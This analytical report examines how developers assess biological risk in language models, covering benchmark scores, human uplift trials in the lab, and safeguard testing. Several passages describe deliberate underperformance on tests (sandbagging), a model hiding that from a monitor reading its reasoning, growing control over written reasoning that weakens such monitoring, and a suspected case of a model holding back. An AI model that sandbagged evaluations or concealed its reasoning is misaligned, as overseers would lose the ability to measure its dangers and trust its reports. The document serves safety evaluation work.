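Thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 realised it was being tested and held back, and sees possible signs of this in its answers to SecureBio. OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra could lower its score on a test of dangerous knowledge from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to. When also told to hide this from a monitor reading its reasoning, it usually could. Those results show that a model could hold back, but they don't show that GPT-6.2 did so on its own initiative. Ordinary differences between models could also explain a slight drop in scores.

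SecureBio's most important finding about GPT-6.2 Astra was that an early version, with the outer biological classifiers off, refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Versions with full safeguards had refused these requests from the start.

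This failure would have mattered most for trusted access. Classifiers still protected the public, but developers switch these off for approved scientists, who would then have been using a model that itself refused almost nothing in this area. A capability score would not have revealed the failure. A developer that relaxes safeguards on a general model therefore needs to test each combination of safeguards it plans to offer, as well as the model weights they share.

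The tests may also need repeating after launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reported regular reruns of its refusal benchmark between early October and early November. Most models' scores were steady, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless biology prompts to about 57%.

OpenAI expects to need a clearer view of Critical, its upper risk threshold, soon. Thezvi quotes its statement that it is beginning to work through four representative scenarios in detail to prepare for a model that crosses this threshold in biology.

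### How Anthropic reaches a judgement

Anthropic combines benchmarks with expert red-teaming and trials in which people attempt tasks with a model's help. On that basis it placed Mythos 5, and later the general model Opus 5.5, at CB-1 but below CB-2.

OpenAI also uses all of these kinds of evidence, but it gives more weight to its numerical thresholds. It explains why Astra is High and not Critical mainly by counting how many thresholds the model exceeded. This would be difficult to do for Anthropic's upper threshold, CB-2, which depends on whether a model could stand in for a world-leading specialist throughout a long project. The judgment of people who do that kind of work is better evidence of this than scores on a set of questions with fixed answers.

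The disadvantage is that outsiders have less to check. Anyone can see that 47 right answers out of 60 is one short of OpenAI's 80% threshold, and can argue about whether 80% is the right number. An expert's impression of a model is much harder to dispute, especially when the details are too dangerous to publish. Anthropic may have been right to place Mythos 5 below CB-2, but readers can't tell how close the decision was, because they have only Anthropic's statement that it was much less clear than before.

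However, OpenAI's numbers can look more exact than they are. Its threshold of 0.60 comes partly from a survey of 14 people, so it also depends on expert judgement. The company has already given two different thresholds for the same protein test.

The two approaches at least give similar results for models of similar ability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored nearly the same on SecureBio's virology test, and each company placed its own model between its lower and upper thresholds. The test is a small part of either assessment, but it would have been a bad sign if the companies had placed two models with such close scores differently.

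## What benchmark scores cannot show

A model that beats virologists on a test of laboratory problems could still be of little use to a novice. The novice has to ask the right questions, notice when an answer is wrong, carry out the lab work, and succeed at every other stage of the project. Benchmarks measure only the model's answers, so researchers have also run trials in which people attempt biology tasks, some with a language model and some without.

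### From answering questions to helping a person

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between using language models and using the internet alone. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Each of these worked either with models or with the internet alone, usually on a single long task. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with model access could consult several of the best models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

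Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with models. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the figure is best read as an odds ratio, because its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) is for one. The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Going from 5 right and 95 wrong to about 18 right and 82 wrong multiplies the odds by about 4.2, but the share of right answers by only about 3.5.

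On SecureBio's virology test, novices averaged 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, which was higher than the average of about 22% for virologists without a model. The novices with models still got almost three-quarters of the questions wrong, though the test gives no credit for partly correct answers.

A model's own score can be a poor guide to how much it helps a novice. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% alone, but novices who could consult models scored only 25.3%. They may have asked poor questions, chosen a weaker model or rejected good advice. Novices with models don't always do worse than models alone. On a test about human pathogens, they matched the average model's score of about 41%. They also outscored the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, but that result is weak evidence because a few participants had found the questions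 online.

The novices were also overconfident. When those with models were completely confident in an answer, they were right about 45% of the time. A confident mistake that would lose one mark on a test can waste weeks in a laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, and concluded that safeguards hardly hinder this kind of use. The figure doesn't support so strong a conclusion about today's products. In September 2025, Anthropic was using real-time biology classifiers only on its Claude Opus 4 family, and only 11% of participants used Opus 4. Many of the others may have used Claude models that had no such classifier.

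### From a plan to the laboratory bench

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts marked the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. A similar experiment in 2023 found no significant difference, so the 2025 models were probably more helpful for planning than earlier ones.

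But a good plan is only a document. Anthropic acknowledges that such trials leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

In 2024, Anthropic had also run a small laboratory trial in which eight people carried out fairly basic procedures. There was no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people had suggested. The result also shows that an absence of uplift isn't always reassuring, because novices may be able to do the work without a model.

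Anthropic then helped to sponsor a larger study, apparently the one Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In that study, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly chose 77 participants to have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with language models blocked.

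The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence. Hong and colleagues told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

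Four people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that models hinder people, and only weak evidence that they don't help. If we hold the internet group's rate at 6.6%, the confidence interval includes true rates for the model group from about 2% to 17%.

The trial was much less sensitive than Hong and colleagues had intended. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models, but the sequence was far harder than they expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

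The other results slightly favour the models. With a model, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without one. This gap just misses the usual standard for statistical significance, but meets it among participants who attended nearly every session. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

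The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a single statistical analysis. They estimated that a novice with a model was 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a small disadvantage to a large benefit, though the analysis put the chance of some benefit at about 85%. The researchers chose this method after seeing how few people had finished, so it should count for less than the comparison they had registered in advance.

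### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | What people had to do | Time allowed | Effect of having a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Answer questions and write code | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Anthropic's planning trials | Write a plan | Up to two days | Much higher marks and fewer critical errors |
| Hong and colleagues | Do laboratory work | 156 hours over eight weeks | No significant difference in completing the core sequence, but faster progress |

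All three used models of roughly the same generation, so better models can't explain why the first two found large effects and the third didn't. The difference more likely comes from the work itself.

Laboratory work involves skills that are hard to convey in text. A novice can learn a lot about handling cells by watching someone do it. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

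The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't catch. For the DNA task, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. Hong and colleagues point out that experts usually write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to judge the reply.

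Some participants may have used the models badly. Photographs might have helped the models diagnose problems, but 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, despite four hours of training. The people who used the models most did no better at growing cells, though, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result.

The length of the test may also matter. A model can find in minutes what a search takes days to find, which is decisive in a test that lasts a few hours, but over eight weeks the internet group could catch up. A result from Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. When they gave every participant the key scientific paper in a long virology task, the advantage of having a model disappeared (53.4% with models and 58.2% without). However, they had accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so it isn't a clean comparison.

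The age of the models matters more when the results are applied to today's products. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, before any of the GPT-Rosalind, Fable or Mythos models existed. A model that makes fewer mistakes with DNA sequences could have removed one of the obstacles that stopped participants, but it would have been less help to someone who kept contaminating their cells. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case for the most advanced models, and the warning has become more important since.

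### From one successful step to a whole project

Even a model that clearly helped with each laboratory task might not help much with a whole project, because failures compound, as in the earlier example of a five-stage attack. The table shows this effect over ten independent steps with the same chance of success.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
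| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The second row shows how the first changes if a model makes success at each step 1.4 times as likely, which is the laboratory trial's estimate for a typical task. The chance of finishing rises almost 30 times, but about 97% of attempts still fail. People who agree on the evidence can therefore disagree about the danger, depending on which of these two figures they emphasise.

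The table leaves out repeat attempts, which can greatly change the chance of success. Someone who can try each step three times, with a 50% chance of success each time, has an 87.5% chance of getting through a given step and a 26% chance of completing all ten. Retrying only works if they can tell that an attempt has failed and have the time and materials to repeat it. Diagnosing failures could therefore help an attacker more than assistance with any particular step, which is a good reason for OpenAI to test troubleshooting.

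Participants in the laboratory trial could repeat each task as often as time allowed, so the success rates already include repeat attempts. Yet fewer than 7% in either group finished the core sequence. Their job was in some ways easier than an attacker's, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and didn't require them to combine their work into one continuous project. But they had eight weeks, while an attacker might have years.

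Benchmark scores can't go into this calculation directly. GPT-6 Astra's raw score of 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench doesn't mean that someone using it has a 48.4% chance of getting past each step. Such tests use problems that people find difficult, while many steps in a real project are routine. A person can also try a model's second suggestion if the first one fails. But the test leaves out mistakes in physically carrying out the work, so the real chance could be higher or lower than the score.

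### Scores that are too high or too low

A developer has to know whether a score reflects the model's ability before asking what it means for an attacker. Contamination can make a score too high if the model saw the questions, or material that gives away the answers, during training. This could easily happen, because participants found benchmark questions online, and anything a person can find on the web may also be in a model's training data.

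OpenAI reported that in a cybersecurity test, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the known software flaw it was given. The model then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used it to succeed. OpenAI warned that knowledge of past flaws may have inflated Astra's perfect score on this test. Unpublished questions reduce the problem, but other details can still reveal the answer, as a variable name did in OpenAI's protein test.

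Scores on a saturated benchmark can be accurate but uninformative. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks, as earlier OpenAI models had. Once several generations of models have beaten every expert, another such result does little to show whether the newest model is more dangerous. The human scores are also less reliable than they appear, because experts often answer only some of a test's questions, as SecureBio notes in another report. An expert and a model may therefore not have faced equally difficult questions.

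Scores can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, more training or longer runs might bring out abilities that its testers missed. An attacker with months to experiment might find some of them.

A model might also recognise that it is being tested and do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI has shown that GPT-6 Astra can do this when told to. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the blogger thezvi, the newer model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. But a model can recognise a test without underperforming on it, and thezvi's suspicion that GPT-6.2 Astra did both in biology is a guess. The model did worse on short quizzes than on Sequitur Research's long simulations, but saturated quizzes could produce the same pattern without sandbagging.

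Developers look for sandbagging partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This check is getting weaker. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules while reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of similar length, GPT-5.5 followed the rules 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. A model that can control its reasoning this well could more easily leave out any mention of an intention to fail.

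OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal the reasoning it needs for a hard problem inside unrelated text. This is more reassuring about complicated schemes than about multiple-choice tests, because choosing a wrong answer on purpose may take hardly any reasoning.

### The World-Class Biology correction

Test conditions can change a score even when the model stays the same. For example, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on World-Class Biology from 61.6% with web search to 59.2% without it.

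Real users can normally search the web, so 61.6% is closer to what someone could get from Astra in practice. The 59.2% figure is better for comparing Astra with other models, which requires the same test conditions. A developer that wants to know both how dangerous a model is and whether it has become more dangerous may need to run the test under both sets of conditions.

The correction didn't change the order of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 67.6%, so Astra was behind by 6.0 points with web search and by 8.4 without it. But many comparisons between models depend on gaps smaller than the correction's 2.4 points. Only two of the four gains from OpenAI's biology training for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 were larger. The gain in medicinal chemistry was exactly 2.4 points, and the gain in genomics was half that.

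Astra's low score is also odd. SecureBio had recorded a gain of about nine points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. Astra's corrected score is almost back down to GPT-5.5's level, although Astra is the stronger model in many other areas. It may have learned less of this material, or its safety training may have made its answers less specific. Either way, a fall in one score is poor evidence that a model has become safer.

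In September, OpenAI had also corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because of a misconfigured test. According to Infobae, the genomics test for GPT-Rosalind-6 used a different configuration from the one customers get. Outsiders can usually learn such details only if the developer discloses them, as OpenAI did in these cases.

### Does the evidence justify the concern?

Some researchers think claims about AI and biological weapons go further than the evidence supports. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on two possible dangers: language models that help people find information and plan, and biological design tools that help them create something new. They judged much of the research to be immature, speculative, or limited in its methods and openness. The available studies suggested that the models of the time posed no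 immediate risk.

Part of their objection is that a high score on a virology quiz doesn't show that a model increases the risk. To show that, a researcher needs a plausible account of how an attack would happen and a sound test of whether the model makes that attack easier, and the score provides neither. It shows that the model knows something an attacker might need, but not that the attacker lacked this knowledge, could use it, or would otherwise have failed.

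The laboratory trial, the largest test so far of novices doing lab work, supports this position. It found that models had no significant effect on whether novices finished the core sequence. Biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% with the internet and 27% with models. Both actual rates were lower, and the large predicted gap between them didn't appear.

The case for precaution starts from the consequences of underestimating the risk. Anthropic accepts that a biological attack with AI's help is unlikely, and that its staff disagree about how large the risk is. But a virus could spread far beyond its first target. Cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have made materials less of an obstacle, so lack of knowledge may now be a larger share of what holds attackers back. On this view, a developer shouldn't wait for proof of the danger, because the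 clearest proof would be an attack.

Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic technical background, though it didn't claim to have shown that the model would. Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that developers and governments should either show that a model doesn't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or add much stronger safeguards before wide release.

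Ruling out any uplift would be very hard. After an eight-week laboratory study with 153 people, Hong and colleagues couldn't exclude the possibility that a model more than doubles a novice's chance of success at a typical task. A developer that restricts a model until it has ruled out any uplift might have to restrict it forever, and the restrictions would hinder honest scientists every day. Precaution is easier to defend if the developer decides in advance how much uplift it would accept and what evidence would lead it to relax the restrictions.

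The two sides are also discussing different models. Peppin and colleagues reviewed evidence on models that are now several generations old, and the laboratory trial is more than a year out of date. Their doubts about the methods still apply to newer models, but the reassuring results may not. Nobody knows how much the models now on sale would help a novice in the laboratory, though that help is more likely to have increased than decreased since mid-2025.

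### What this means for the two designs

Benchmarks are most useful to a developer for finding out whether two models have different knowledge. If GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 take the same test under the same conditions, many of the test's faults affect both scores equally. The difference between the scores is therefore more reliable than either score alone, unless both are near the maximum score or one model refuses more questions than the other.

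A trial with people would be a very expensive way to answer the same question. Suppose 6.6% of novices could finish the core sequence with one model, and a second model made success 1.4 times as likely. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The difference between a biology model and the general model it came from is probably even smaller. Developers will therefore have to keep using benchmarks to compare weights, and can save trials for testing whether models of a given generation help at all.

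But the two designs differ in more than weights. The trials by Anthropic and by Hong and colleagues used models with some or all safeguards removed, which is sensible for measuring the worst a model could do. Their results therefore describe neither a public product with its classifiers on nor a restricted one with monitoring. A general model with removable safeguards and a separate biology model could score the same but carry different risks if one developer caught misuse in a day and the other took a month.

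Those trials also studied novices, who are the wrong people for judging a restricted product. OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to trusted organisations, whose scientists can recognise a bad answer and already know how to work in a laboratory. The novices lacked both skills. Hong and colleagues suggest that these skills are why trained researchers seem to benefit more from AI. A model that hardly helps a novice could therefore help an expert a great deal. Restricting a powerful model to experts removes the least capable users and keeps those who can do the most with it. Expertise doesn't guarantee good intentions, as the scientists whom Anthropic blocked in September show.

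Vetting and monitoring need their own tests. A developer could have outsiders submit fictitious applications and count how many are approved. It could also ask trusted specialists to imitate gradual misuse of an approved account, using a harmless substitute for the dangerous work, and measure how long a reviewer takes to notice. These results would be better evidence of a trusted-access programme's safety than another few points on a virology test.

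Weak evidence is also a reason to prefer safeguards that a developer can easily change. If a new trial showed that a model was more or less dangerous than its scores suggested, a developer could adjust a classifier within weeks, but it couldn't change the model's training data so quickly. Building the division into the weights is therefore justified only for a capability that developers have good reason, beyond a benchmark score, to think is dangerous.
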